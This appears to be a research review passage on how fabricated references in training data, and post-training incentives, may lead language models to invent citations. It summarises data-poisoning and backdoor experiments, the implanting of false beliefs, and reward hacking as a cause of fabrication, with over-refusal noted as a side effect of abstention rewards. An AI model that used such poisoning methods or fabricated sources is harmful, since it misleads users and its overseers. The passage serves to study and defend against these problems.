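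The false articles concentrated on a few topics, so on those topics they made up much more than 0.001 percent of what the model could learn from. According to TechSpot, the models also produced more harmful content on medical subjects that the researchers had not targeted. If so, false documents can do more than teach the claims they contain, but this finding concerns harmful medical advice, not invented sources.

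Alber and colleagues estimated that a model trained on two trillion tokens would need 40,000 such articles for a similar effect, assuming that the number needed grows with the size of the corpus. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that for one kind of behaviour the number hardly grows. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, and gave the larger ones proportionally more text. In every case 250 documents were enough and 100 were not, although the 250 made up 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's training text and only 0.00016 percent of the largest one's.

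The behaviour was a backdoor, a response that appears only after a particular trigger phrase. In this case the response was gibberish. The trigger appears nowhere else in the corpus, so no other text trains the model to respond to it differently. A model trained on a false claim about vaccines, by contrast, is also trained on many true statements that can counteract it, and a larger corpus contains more of them. The constant of 250 is therefore not an estimate of how many articles it would take to make a model repeat a medical falsehood.

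It may be more relevant to memorising a fabricated reference. A corpus seldom contains a statement that a particular article does not exist, so little counteracts the false entry. It is not known whether the number of copies or their share of the corpus matters more in that case. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a related backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, so a false entry might fade as well.

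### Implanting a false claim

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how deeply a model can absorb a false claim. They implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model that had already completed its ordinary training. For each claim, they trained the model on machine-written articles, reports and other documents that presented the claim as true. The models generally used the claim in practical tasks and kept to it when a second model argued against it. For example, a model trained to believe that cakes should be baked at 450°F instead of 350°F also used the false temperature when it wrote software for an oven.

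Slocum and colleagues compared training sets of 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents. Models typically began to answer in line with a false claim at between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or about one to five million tokens. They needed fewer documents to learn plausible claims than absurd ones, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law, and they stuck to the plausible claims more consistently when questioned. Fabricated references usually accompany plausible statements, so they are among the easier falsehoods for models to learn.

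Slocum and colleagues rewrote the documents so that the people and institutions in them were well known, believable but fictional, or absent. This made no difference to how well the models learned the claims. It mattered far more that the documents were consistent with each other and stated the claim directly. Citing an expert, real or invented, therefore seems to add little to a model's acceptance of a claim. But every version of the documents supported the same falsehood, so the experiment does not show which claim a model would favour if a well-sourced article contradicted a badly sourced one.

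### Keeping the claim and losing the details

*Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) tested models trained on real misinformation from Facebook. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, posts said that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, 183 people had faced legal action, and police had charged 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires. Tian and Rizoiu trained one set of models on the posts, another on corrected versions and a third on unrelated text, using the same number of tokens for each. They then asked the models for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires.

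Models trained on the false posts mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 after the corrected posts and 1 of 36 after the unrelated text. Only seven of the 15 answers gave the number 183, while others gave 13, 18 or 133. In a follow-up, Tian and Rizoiu varied the number and the wording separately. Passages that mentioned "arrests for arson" but gave the correct number, 24, still led to the arson claim in 58 percent of answers. Passages that gave 183 but described the charges correctly never led to the arson claim.

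Similarly, a model might fail to reproduce the volume and page numbers of a nonexistent article but still repeat its supposed finding, perhaps citing a different source. Searching the model's output for the original reference would then miss the repeated finding.

Direct questions can mislead in other ways too. In another experiment, Tian and Rizoiu trained eight models on 1,000 false statements about the capital of each of several countries. When asked to choose between the true and false capitals, the models favoured the false one in at least 95.8 percent of cases. The models then answered yes-or-no questions, and their answers selected one of eight cities. They selected the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than after training on true statements, although overall accuracy fell by up to 26 points. An experiment on fabricated references should therefore also test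 whether a model uses the false claim in its reasoning.

| Work | False material | Amount | Share of training text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alber and colleagues | Medical misinformation | About 2,000 articles | 0.001% | Harmful completions up 4.8% |
| Souly and colleagues | Trigger phrase followed by gibberish | 250 documents | 0.00016–0.0035% | Gibberish after the trigger at every model size |
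| Slocum and colleagues | One false claim per model | 2,000–10,000 documents | About half the documents | Answers begin to follow the claim |
| Tian and Rizoiu | Bushfire posts | 100 passages | 1.76% | Arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers |

The shares in the table are not comparable because Alber and colleagues and Souly and colleagues mixed false documents into pretraining, while the other two teams briefly trained an existing model further on text where false content was prominent. *Layer of Truth* (2025) goes further, using training text in which 10 to 100 percent of the statements about the tested facts are false. Such high shares help researchers see an effect, but do not predict what a few hundred fabricated references would do in a corpus of trillions of tokens.

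### Model collapse

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., *Nature*, 2024) describes model collapse, the gradual deterioration of models that learn from other models' output. In the basic set-up, the first model learns from human data and each later model learns only from the previous model's output, with rare material disappearing first.

Works with few mentions tend to disappear first when each model trains on the previous model's output. Suppose each model reproduces the frequencies in its training text perfectly, and developers draw a new corpus of the same size from it. A work that appeared once in the old corpus has a probability of about e⁻¹, or 37 percent, of not appearing in the new one, in which case the next model cannot learn of it. After ten rounds of training and sampling, about 84 percent of the works that began with one mention are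 gone. A work with many mentions will almost certainly survive the early rounds.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that developers do not throw away their old data. When the researchers kept the human data and added each round of synthetic data to it, the models no longer collapsed. The simplest case is a model that estimates a single number. Let each new batch of data introduce an independent error with variance *v*. If every batch replaces the last, the errors add up:

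variance after *n* rounds = *n*·*v*

If the batches accumulate, the newest one makes up only 1/*n* of the data, so its error counts for 1/*n* as much:

variance after *n* rounds = *v*·(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) < (π²/6)·*v* ≈ 1.64·*v*

After ten rounds, the variance is 10*v* if each round's data replaces the earlier data and 1.55*v* if the data accumulates. With accumulation, the variance approaches (π²/6)*v*, about 1.64*v*, as the rounds continue. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) is named after this limit and extends the result to other statistical models.

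*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) is more pessimistic, showing that a mixture of real and synthetic data generally gives worse results than real data alone unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. But it holds the total amount of data fixed, so every synthetic example replaces a real one. Much of the disagreement comes from such assumptions and from different definitions of collapse. The strictest definition listed in *Context Collapse* (2026) counts any increase in error. The position paper *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) stresses the difference between replacing data and accumulating it. When data accumulates, the error stays bounded even though the real share falls towards zero.

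More recent experiments use milder conditions. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) tests training data that is up to 50 percent synthetic over one to three rounds, which is closer to what developers might do than training on only machine output.

Learning a false citation is a different problem from collapse. Collapse affects the whole range of a model's output and develops over several generations, while a model can learn one false statement in a single round of training, whether a person or a machine wrote it. Keeping all the old data prevents errors from growing without limit, but it also keeps every fabricated reference in that data. A model could therefore show no sign of collapse and still reproduce Elsevier's sample reference.

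Training on synthetic text could indirectly lead a model to invent more citations if it removed correct entries for obscure papers, because the model would have less to reproduce when someone asked about those papers. *ForTIFAI* (2025) illustrates a similar drift with a passage about the basketball player Michael Jordan's gambling, whose facts quickly change over six rounds of training on a model's own output. The effect on references remains untested.

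### Does false text teach a habit?

Training on false documents can teach a model something more general than the facts in them. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained models on documents about many different false facts, each with its fact stated at the top, to make them accept new false facts in a prompt. The more facts the training included, the more often the models did so. But the researchers designed the documents to teach this general rule, which fabricated references scattered through ordinary articles don't demonstrate as clearly.

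*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) trains a model on answers that add a wrong author to a real work. In one example, the prompt supplies the correct record for a 2001 work by Eliezer Yudkowsky, and the training answer lists Stuart Russell as a co-author. The test prompt asks about the same work in slightly different words. If the model adds Russell again, it may have learned only that one mistake.

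A rival explanation is that models learn to fabricate citations during post-training, not from false references in the corpus. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) asked open-weight models 900 questions on law, science and medicine before and after post-training. The fabrication rate was 4.8 percent in base models, which had only completed pretraining, and 56.7 percent after post-training. Each base model and its later versions had learned from the same pretraining text, so fabricated references in that text cannot explain the difference by themselves.

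Post-trained models also fabricated much more when the prompt asked for citations, while the three original base models fabricated less. Asking for a longer answer did not have the same effect. Naboulsi suspects reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training without doing what the score is meant to measure. An evaluator who does not check sources may prefer an answer with more of them. But Naboulsi had predicted that post-training would raise fabrication most where real sources were hardest to produce, and it did not. The models may simply have learned to follow instructions, including requests for sources they did not have.

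The result also does not rule out the training data as a cause, because post-training includes its own example answers, and some of those may contain references that nobody checked. The 56.7 percent figure may be somewhat high, because the automated judge sometimes failed to find real works. As Naboulsi notes, only an experiment that changes the reward during training could show that the reward causes fabrication.

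Published papers cannot settle how often models reproduce false citations from their training data. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* calls this "contamination inheritance", but does not establish how many of the citations it classed as total fabrications arose this way.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have trained matched models with and without fabricated references and then compared the references they write. In a simple design, researchers would prepare four versions of a collection of articles, differing only in the references at selected places.

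| Version | References at the selected places | What it helps to separate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The real works that the articles cited | Baseline |
| Fabricated | Nonexistent works | Effect of false references |
| Obscure | Real works that appear just as rarely | Falsity from rarity |
| None | No references | Effect of the claim from effect of its source |

The third version, which cites obscure papers, matters most because in training text a reference to a nonexistent paper looks just like a reference to an obscure one. If models trained on the fabricated and obscure versions invented references equally often, the falsity of the references would have had no effect. The rates could still differ, because fabricated references follow their own patterns. Zhao and colleagues found that fabricated references tend to name researchers with many publications, and training on many such references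 might strengthen a model's association between famous names and stock titles.

To study memorisation, researchers would need to vary how often one fabricated reference appears. To study whether models pick up the habit of fabricating references, they would need to vary the share of all references that are fabricated, starting near the 0.27 percent that Zhao and colleagues estimate for PubMed Central and going well above it. Some of the claims attached to the references should be false, so that researchers can also measure whether the models learn the false claims.

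All the models would then receive identical post-training, since Naboulsi's results suggest that this stage has a large effect. With web search switched off, the researchers would record three outcomes: whether a model reproduces the planted references, whether it uses the false claims when answering direct and indirect questions, and how often it invents references on subjects the selected articles don't cover. They should also report abstentions.

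Experiments on false documents need a control model trained on the same amount of truthful text, because further training can itself lower a model's scores. After Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on false statements about capitals, its score on a broad knowledge test fell by 4.4 percentage points. A model given the same amount of truthful training lost almost as much, so the false statements accounted for only about 0.3 points of the drop. *Recursive LLM Degradation in Biomedical Question Answering* (2026) uses a similar control, comparing models trained repeatedly on synthetic answers with models trained repeatedly on human-written ones.

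Detecting a small effect on how often models fabricate references would require a large test. If the control models fabricated 20 percent of their references, researchers would need about 1,100 references per version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 25 percent, and about 26,000 to have the same chance of detecting a rise to 21 percent. Clustering among the references would raise both numbers.

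Researchers would have to train several models on each version of the corpus, because results vary between training runs and testing more references on one model would not show that variation. The three models that Tian and Rizoiu trained on the bushfire posts repeated the arson claim in 5, 2 and 8 of 12 answers. Training several models is affordable if they are small and open, but expensive if they are the size of a leading model. Researchers would also have to keep the fabricated references off the public web, where later crawls could collect them.

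## What reaches training corpora and what cleaning removes

A fabricated reference can influence a later model through training only if a developer collects a text containing it and keeps that text after filtering. Most leading companies do not publish their training data, so the best evidence comes from open models. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes how the Allen Institute for AI assembled the 5.9 trillion tokens used to train its model of that name.

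| Source | Share of training tokens | Collected up to | Tokens used ÷ tokens available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages from Common Crawl | 76.1% | December 2024 | 0.55 |
| Academic PDFs | 13.6% | December 2024 | 0.83 |
| arXiv papers | 0.86% | April 2023 | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 0.04% | March 2023 | 0.68 |

The rest is code and mathematical web pages. A figure above 1 in the last column means the developers repeated the material. The model trained on the average arXiv paper more than twice.

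The corpus therefore draws on most of the places where researchers have found fabricated references, but much of it is too old to contain many that came from chatbots. The steepest rise in fabricated references began in mid-2024, more than a year after the arXiv and Wikipedia copies end. The web pages and PDFs cover only the first months of that rise, and nothing in the corpus dates from 2025. Researchers still train on it, and *SwaFlow* (November 2026) describes a new set of models that use the same mix.

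Commercial models from 2025 may also have missed most of the rise. Niimi gives GPT-4.1's knowledge cut-off as June 2024, and *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) gives August 2024 for Google's Gemma 3. Newer models have presumably trained on later text, but their developers seldom say which text they used.

Biomedical articles also reach training corpora. *MEDITRON-70B* (2023) describes a medical model trained on full-text PubMed papers, though its developers removed the reference lists first.

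### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

The best-known attempt to trace an error through training data concerns a meaningless phrase rather than a citation. In November 2022 a Russian chemist pointed out the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" in a published paper. Retraction Watch (2025) reports that Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who investigates suspect papers, then suggested that it came from a two-column article from 1959. In that article, "vegetative" appears in the left column directly opposite "electron microscopy" in the right, so software that misses the gap between the columns reads them as one phrase.

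In *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025) traced the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" to two scanned articles from the 1950s and two Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019. The Iranian papers probably got it separately, through a mistranslation of "scanning electron microscopy", a standard technique, because the Farsi words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot. By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers containing the phrase.

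The researchers had several models continue passages from the original papers. GPT-3, released in 2020, consistently produced the nonsense phrase, and the later GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 also produced it, but the older GPT-2 and BERT did not. After comparing what is known about the models' training data, the researchers concluded that GPT-3 had most likely learned the phrase from Common Crawl. That is plausible, since Mozilla Foundation's *How Common Crawl Data Infrastructure Shaped the Battle Royale over Generative AI* puts Common Crawl's share of GPT-3's tokens at over 80 percent.

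This is good evidence that several models learned the phrase in training, but its route into the training data is inferred. Nobody has reported finding the faulty text in the copy of Common Crawl that OpenAI used. Witzenberger told Freethink that the contrast with older models shows when the contamination happened. But GPT-2 could have been trained on the same text without memorising it, because GPT-3 is more than a hundred times larger and larger models memorise more.

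The prompts also limit what can be concluded from the result. A model that has memorised a badly scanned page may continue that page with the phrase but never use it elsewhere. Asking the model for help with ordinary methods sections, and checking whether the phrase appears, would show how far the error affects normal use.

The tracing also did not show that language models put the phrase into later papers. Two of the papers are older than GPT-3, and most of those that Magazinov found had authors from Iran, which fits the translation error. He suspected that a model had also contributed, but nobody has tested this. The case is therefore much stronger evidence that errors pass from publications into models than that they pass from models back into publications.

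### Searching a corpus for a false reference

Common Crawl was too large for Snoswell and colleagues to search, but *Infini-gram* (2024) introduced a public search engine that finds exact strings in four smaller corpora: Dolma, RedPajama, the Pile and C4. It uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. This sorting puts all occurrences of a phrase next to each other. The software finds the first and last occurrences by repeatedly halving the part of the list left to search, then calculates the count from their positions.

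A suffix array takes up several times as much space as the text it indexes. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a compressed index that takes up 44 percent as much space as the text. The index covers 46 terabytes of text, including the Pile, a filtered web corpus called DCLM-baseline, and three Common Crawl snapshots from January to March 2025. The public website counts the occurrences of a short phrase in under half a second and can display the documents that contain it.

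Elsevier's sample reference would be a good one to look for, because hundreds of papers had cited it before the 2025 snapshots. The title alone is a poor search string, since an ordinary sentence could contain "the art of writing a scientific article". Searching for the surnames Van der Geer and Hanraads together is much safer. An exact search also misses any copy with a different capital letter, initial or line break. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026), which counts stock phrases in the Pile and Dolma, partly handles this by searching for each phrase with and without an initial capital, and with straight and curly apostrophes, then adding the counts.

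The researcher then has to read the documents, because some will be Elsevier's guidelines or Harzing's articles about the error. Searching for a few real papers with similar numbers of citations would also help. If the corpus contains few citations of those papers too, a low count for the false reference means little.

The count applies only to the corpus searched. *Who Put the I in AI?* uses one version of Dolma as a stand-in for the somewhat different mix used to train OLMo 2, so its counts for that model are approximate. The Common Crawl snapshots are unfiltered, so a match there does not show that a reference survived cleaning. They also predate most of the papers that cite the nonexistent Williamson article.

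*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that takes an answer from an OLMo model and finds passages that appear word for word in the model's 4.6 trillion training tokens, usually within five seconds. A match cannot continue past a full stop, and references contain many of them, so the tool may match a title but show the rest of the entry only in fragments, if at all. Its developers also warn that a match does not show that the document caused the output. A model can generate a title made of stock terms without having seen that title before.

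No published study seems to have used these tools to look for a known fabricated reference.

### Estimating the dose

A rough calculation shows how small a part of a corpus these references could be. Zhao and colleagues estimate 146,932 fabricated references for 2025 in the repositories they studied. Suppose each takes 30 tokens and all of them enter a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, the size that *AICC* (2025) gives for the web corpus FineWeb. Then

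146,932 × 30 ≈ 4.4 million tokens

4.4 million / 15 trillion ≈ 0.00003 percent

Google Scholar once listed 43 documents citing the Williamson article. A single reference repeated in that many documents adds up to 1,290 tokens, or about one in every 12 billion.

| False text | Amount | Share of training text | How concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fabricated references from 2025 | 4.4 million tokens | 0.00003% | Tens of thousands of different references |
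| One reference in 43 documents | 1,290 tokens | 0.000000009% | At most 43 copies |
| Medical misinformation (Alber and colleagues) | 1 million tokens | 0.001% | A few topics |
| Backdoor (Souly and colleagues) | 250 documents | 0.00016% in the largest model | One response |
| Implanted claim (Slocum and colleagues) | 1–5 million tokens | About half the documents | One claim |

As a share of a 15-trillion-token corpus, the year's fabricated references come to about a thirtieth of the dose in the medical experiment. Matching that dose would take about five million references. The experiments used all their tokens to teach one claim or a few related ones, whereas most fabricated references are unrelated, so a model gets little training on any one of them. Comparing absolute token counts is therefore misleading, even though the references' 4.4 million tokens exceed the medical dose and fall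 within the range that implanted a false claim.

The repeated reference is closer to the levels in the memorisation studies, which were 33 occurrences for a web address in GPT-2 and about 90 citations before GPT-4.1's references began to improve. But the Williamson citations come in so many versions that each one would probably appear in a model's training data no more than a few times. Elsevier's sample reference is a far better candidate for memorisation because authors copied it in much more uniform wording.

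Several of the assumptions could be wrong by a large factor:

- A reference with many authors and a DOI can easily take 60 tokens or more, which would double the share.
- The count leaves out books, news sites, most web pages and many journals, as well as extra copies of the same paper on other sites.
- Developers often give scientific text extra weight. If a corpus the size of Olmo 3's included every reference and repeated them as often as its arXiv papers, the share would rise sixfold to 0.00018 percent.
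- Filtering and the removal of reference lists would lower the share, possibly to zero.

To estimate whether a model will learn to cite nonexistent works, it makes more sense to measure fabricated references as a share of all references than as a share of all tokens. In August 2025, about 0.27 percent of references in new PubMed Central papers were fabricated, which is thousands of times their share of tokens. Older papers lower the share of fabricated references in a full corpus, and nobody knows what share would be enough to change how a model cites.

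### Too rare to matter, or a feedback loop

Tay thinks false references are "far too infrequent" in training data to have much influence on what models write. But Zhao and colleagues warn that "tomorrow's models will learn today's hallucinations", because developers often train on open-access papers that contain fabricated references.

Neither view is based on a direct test. Tay was writing about old human errors, and Zhao and colleagues did not train any models. They support their claim of a loop by citing Shumailov and colleagues' study of model collapse, which did not examine whether models learn particular false references.

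The dose estimate supports Tay's argument for the great majority of individual references, which appear once or a few times among trillions of tokens. The nonsense phrase suggests that his argument has limits. Snoswell and colleagues identified only four papers from before GPT-3 that contained the phrase, although the web may have held many copies of them. A model may learn an unusual string from few appearances because little other text continues it differently.

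*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, an analysis by Ansari, presents one fabricated reference as an example of a citation spreading through training data. A paper at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, cites a nonexistent article called "Neuralrgb-d: Neural representations for depth estimation and scene mapping". The same reference appears in the first version of an arXiv preprint on endoscopy, whose authors corrected it in later versions. Ansari infers that a language model learned the reference from the preprint and reproduced it.

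The shared reference is evidence of a connection, but training is the least likely explanation. The preprint dates from December 2024, and authors submitted their NeurIPS papers in May 2025. A developer would have had to collect the preprint, train a model on it and release that model within about five months, and the model would have had to memorise the reference from very few copies. The NeurIPS authors could have copied the entry, or a chatbot could have found the preprint in a web search. Two chatbots could also have invented the same reference.

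Even if a model learns a false statement in pretraining, later training may suppress it. Kalai and colleagues note that base models can repeat errors from their training data and that post-training reduces some of them, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Developers know about those errors, but they are unlikely to know about a citation to a nonexistent article on school governance.

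Tay is therefore probably right about most individual references. A feedback loop is still possible for the few that appear in hundreds of documents, and for the general tendency to cite works that do not exist.

### Filters that judge the writing

Developers already discard most of the text they collect. The Olmo 3 team began with 252.6 billion web documents. Filters for length, language, repetition, symbols and spam removed 84.6 percent of them, and deduplication cut the remaining 38.7 billion to 9.7 billion. The last deduplication stage looks for repeated strings of at least 500 bytes. The full Schleider reference is less than half that long, so this stage would not remove it however many articles contained it.

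Many developers then use a model to score what remains. *CuraWeb* (2026) scores each document for writing, coherence, completeness and safety, and discards any that falls below the threshold on at least one of the four. This cut the corpus from 34.2 billion to 23.2 billion documents. A well-written article with a fabricated reference can pass all four tests.

Quality scores might favour machine-written text. Olmo 3's developers trained their quality classifier on examples of good text that included chatbot conversations. It is unknown whether this raises the share of fabricated references in the corpus.

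Filters also remove good text. Dolma, the Allen Institute's earlier corpus, drops lines that do not end in punctuation, then drops the whole page if that removes more than half its lines. *DeGenTWeb* (2026), a study of websites that consist mainly of machine-generated text, abandoned the second step because menus and footers caused it to discard many valid pages. The first step may delete references that end in a DOI or a web address, whether they are real or fabricated.

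Strict filtering may not be worthwhile when enough computing power is available. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) compared an unfiltered sample of Common Crawl with five filtered versions, the strictest of which kept only 2.1 percent of the text. Small models did better on filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did best on the unfiltered sample. Even documents with their words in random order helped the larger models.

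Mohri and colleagues measured how well the models predicted other text, not whether their statements were true, so this result does not show that fabricated references are harmless. They name false content that looks like high-quality text as a possible exception. They did not find much of it in Common Crawl, but their copy ends before 2023, so it contains almost nothing written with ChatGPT.

Removing machine-written text would target the likely source more directly. A detector scores each document, and the developer drops those above a threshold. No one seems to have measured how many fabricated references this removes, but Wiki Education's audit suggests how much else it would remove. About one in 15 of the Wikipedia articles its detector flagged cited a nonexistent source, although many of the others had other serious problems. A perfect detector would remove about a quarter of all web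 pages, including sound ones that people had only edited with a model. It would still miss a human-written paper whose author had pasted in a chatbot's references.

### Dates and retractions

A developer could avoid nearly all references invented by chatbots by using only text from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Older fabrications such as Elsevier's sample would remain, and the model would learn nothing in training about later events or research. This is a bad trade for scientific papers. Zhao and colleagues estimate that even in August 2025, fewer than 0.4 percent of the references in new arXiv papers were fabricated. Olmo 3's developers chose an old copy of arXiv mainly because it preserves mathematical notation, not to avoid fabricated references.

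An early cut-off also excludes later corrections. When the Olmo 3 team found several nearly identical web pages, it kept the one with the latest crawl date. If an author corrected a false reference between crawls, this rule favours the corrected page.

Dropping retracted papers is simple, because a program can compare each paper's DOI with a list of retractions. But doing so would currently remove very few fabricated references, because publishers had acted on only about 45 of the 2,810 affected papers in Topaz's audit. If publishers retracted all 2,810, developers would lose only 0.11 percent of the papers in that audit.

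### Checking references before training

None of the filters that *Olmo 3* describes for web pages or PDFs checks whether cited works exist. Such a check would extract each reference, look it up in bibliographic databases, and remove either the reference or the entire document if the search found nothing. The results would depend heavily on the quality of that search. In Zhao and colleagues' study, removing non-academic sources and correcting badly extracted titles cut the unmatched share from 4.9 to 1.54 percent before they searched Google Scholar.

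Most of those unmatched references were real, so deleting every paper that contains one would be very wasteful. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 recent papers with 50 references each. Let 1.54 percent of the references be real but unmatched and 0.27 percent fabricated, the rate for PubMed Central in August 2025. Of the 50,000 references, 770 are real works that the search missed and 135 are fabricated. If all of them are scattered at random, the share of papers with at least one unmatched reference is

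1 − (1 − 0.0181)⁵⁰ ≈ 60 percent

| | Papers |
|---|---|
| Deleted because of an unmatched reference | 599 |
| Of these, with at least one fabricated reference | 126 |
| Of these, with none | 473 |

Nearly four-fifths of the deleted papers would contain no fabricated reference. In practice, the rule would delete fewer than 599 papers because unmatched references cluster in certain papers, but the ratio was even worse in the audit of language-processing conferences by Sakai and colleagues. Deleting all 2,950 papers they found suspicious would have removed a sixth of the collection, including nine papers without a confirmed fabrication for every paper with one.

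Deleting whole papers would not be justified even if the check were perfect. The 126 affected papers in the example contain 6,300 references, and only 135 of those are fabricated.

Removing only the unmatched references would keep the papers in the corpus, but it would also remove 770 real references. These would tend to be to theses, regional journals and other obscure works, which models already cite badly. Sentences that relied on fabricated references would also stay in the corpus, now without any source.

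A simpler option is to remove all reference lists, which some developers already do for other reasons. The MEDITRON team removed them because it thought they would interfere with learning to write ordinary prose. *Unfolding Scientific Papers into Multi-Turn Generation Trajectories for Continued Pre-Training* (2026) removes both reference lists and citation markers from arXiv papers, so that the text does not point to material the model never receives. Removing the lists eliminates their fabricated entries without any searching, but it also eliminates the real ones, so a model without web search might invent more references. Neither team reports testing this.

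### Labels and weights

Instead of deleting text, a developer can label each document with its source, date or type and include the label in training. The model could then learn that reference lists in journal articles are more reliable than those on anonymous websites, and users could ask for output in the style of the more reliable source. This method has not been tested on fabricated references. One problem is that a label covers the whole document, including any fabricated references in it. Nearly three-quarters of the affected Dutch articles appeared in recognised journals, so a label for reputable journals would also make their fabricated references seem reliable. Slocum and colleagues also found that changing the people and institutions in false documents did not affect how well models learned the claim, which suggests that such signals may have little effect on models.

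Down-weighting means using some documents less often in training. The Olmo 3 team sorts its web text into 480 groups by topic and quality, and chooses how much of each to use. A developer could similarly use papers with several unmatched references half as often, since these are much more likely to contain a fabricated one. This would halve the model's exposure to the fabricated references and to everything else in those papers, but a sound paper flagged by mistake would still contribute something. Nobody seems to have measured the effect on how models cite.

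Down-weighting scientific text in general would go against current practice. The Olmo 3 team chose its data proportions by training many small models on different mixes and comparing their test scores. The best mix contained a far larger share of science and technology text than the web does.

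## Training models not to invent sources

Users will ask a model for references it does not have, however clean its training text is. Post-training largely determines how the model responds. Naboulsi's models fabricated far more often after this stage. Developers can change post-training so that the model abstains or cites more carefully, or change the system around the model so that it never writes a reference itself.

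### When guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues compare a language model to a student taking an exam. If a right answer earns a point and a wrong answer scores no lower than a blank, the student should always write something. They examined ten popular benchmarks in 2025 and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Developers who tune a model to score well on such tests therefore also tune it to guess. Web search does not remove the incentive, because guessing still improves the expected score whenever the search finds nothing useful.

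A penalty for wrong answers can make abstention worthwhile. Let a right answer earn 1 point, a wrong answer cost *k* points and "I don't know" earn 0. If the model is right with probability *p*, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p)·k

which is above zero only if

p > k / (1 + k)

With a penalty of *k* = *t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong answer, answering improves the model's expected score only when its confidence is above the threshold *t*. Kalai and colleagues want test designers to state the threshold and the penalty in each question, so that the model can use them to decide whether to answer.

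Suppose a model is 60 percent sure that a reference it could offer is correct.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence needed | Expected score at 60% | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.60 | Answer |
| 1 | 50% | 0.20 | Answer |
| 2 | 67% | −0.20 | Abstain |
| 3 | 75% | −0.60 | Abstain |
| 9 | 90% | −3.00 | Abstain |

The model breaks even at a penalty of 1.5. Kalai and colleagues give the penalty for a 75 percent threshold as 2, but their formula gives 3.

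People usually ask for several references at once, which makes caution more important. Suppose the examiner marks a whole list wrong if one entry is fabricated, and the model is 95 percent sure of each of eight references. If the errors are independent, the chance that the whole list is correct is 0.95⁸, or about 66 percent. If the threshold for giving a list is a 75 percent chance that it is correct, the model should offer only five of the references.

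The scoring rule can change which model looks better. Kalai and colleagues cite OpenAI's results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24 percent right and 75 percent wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22 percent right and 26 percent wrong and abstained on the rest. The older model is slightly ahead on accuracy, but if each wrong answer lost a point, it would score −51 per hundred questions and the newer one −4. A model that abstained every time would score 0, higher than both.

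Guessing for points probably explains only part of why models fabricate references. Naboulsi's open-weight models went through post-training in stages, starting with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers and its own answers are not scored. After that stage alone, the odds of fabrication were ten times those of the base models. They rose to about 17 times after the later stages, which use preferences or rewards. Imitating well-sourced answers may be enough to teach a model to cite sources even when it has none.

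Telling a model about the penalty does not always work either. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) found that leading models almost never abstained on mathematics, medical and science questions, even when the prompt warned of severe penalties. But when a prompt told Naboulsi's smaller models that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation, the share of answers with a citation fell from 68 to 32 percent.

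### Teaching a model to abstain

Developers can teach a model to abstain by supervised fine-tuning. They ask it many questions, find the ones it gets wrong, and train it to answer those with "I don't know". In reinforcement learning, the model instead writes its own answers, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. Mohamadi and colleagues use the scoring rule above as the reward: 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining, and a chosen penalty for an error.

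Several of these methods have the model answer the same question repeatedly and compare each answer's reward with the group's average. Suppose a model is asked for a reference eight times, fabricates one six times and abstains twice. If an error earns −1 and an abstention earns 0, the average is −0.75. Abstaining scores 0.75 above that, so training makes it more likely. If errors and abstentions earned the same reward, the model would learn nothing from this group.

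The same arithmetic can lead to over-refusal. *KARL* (2026) points out that when every attempt in a group is wrong, any reward for abstaining above the reward for an error favours abstention. Such groups dominate the training signal for abstention, and the model can end up abstaining far too often. In groups with at least one right answer, however, *TruthRL* (2025) reports that abstention became rarer during training. The balance therefore depends on how hard the training questions are. For references, over-refusal would mostly affect obscure works. Someone asking about a little-studied disorder would get fewer real papers as well as fewer invented ones.

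Adjusting the reward can reduce this drawback. In mathematics experiments, *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for abstaining substantially reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) varies the reward according to how consistent the model's attempts are. This method kept accuracy at its original level, but beat a fixed reward on only 17 of 31 datasets.

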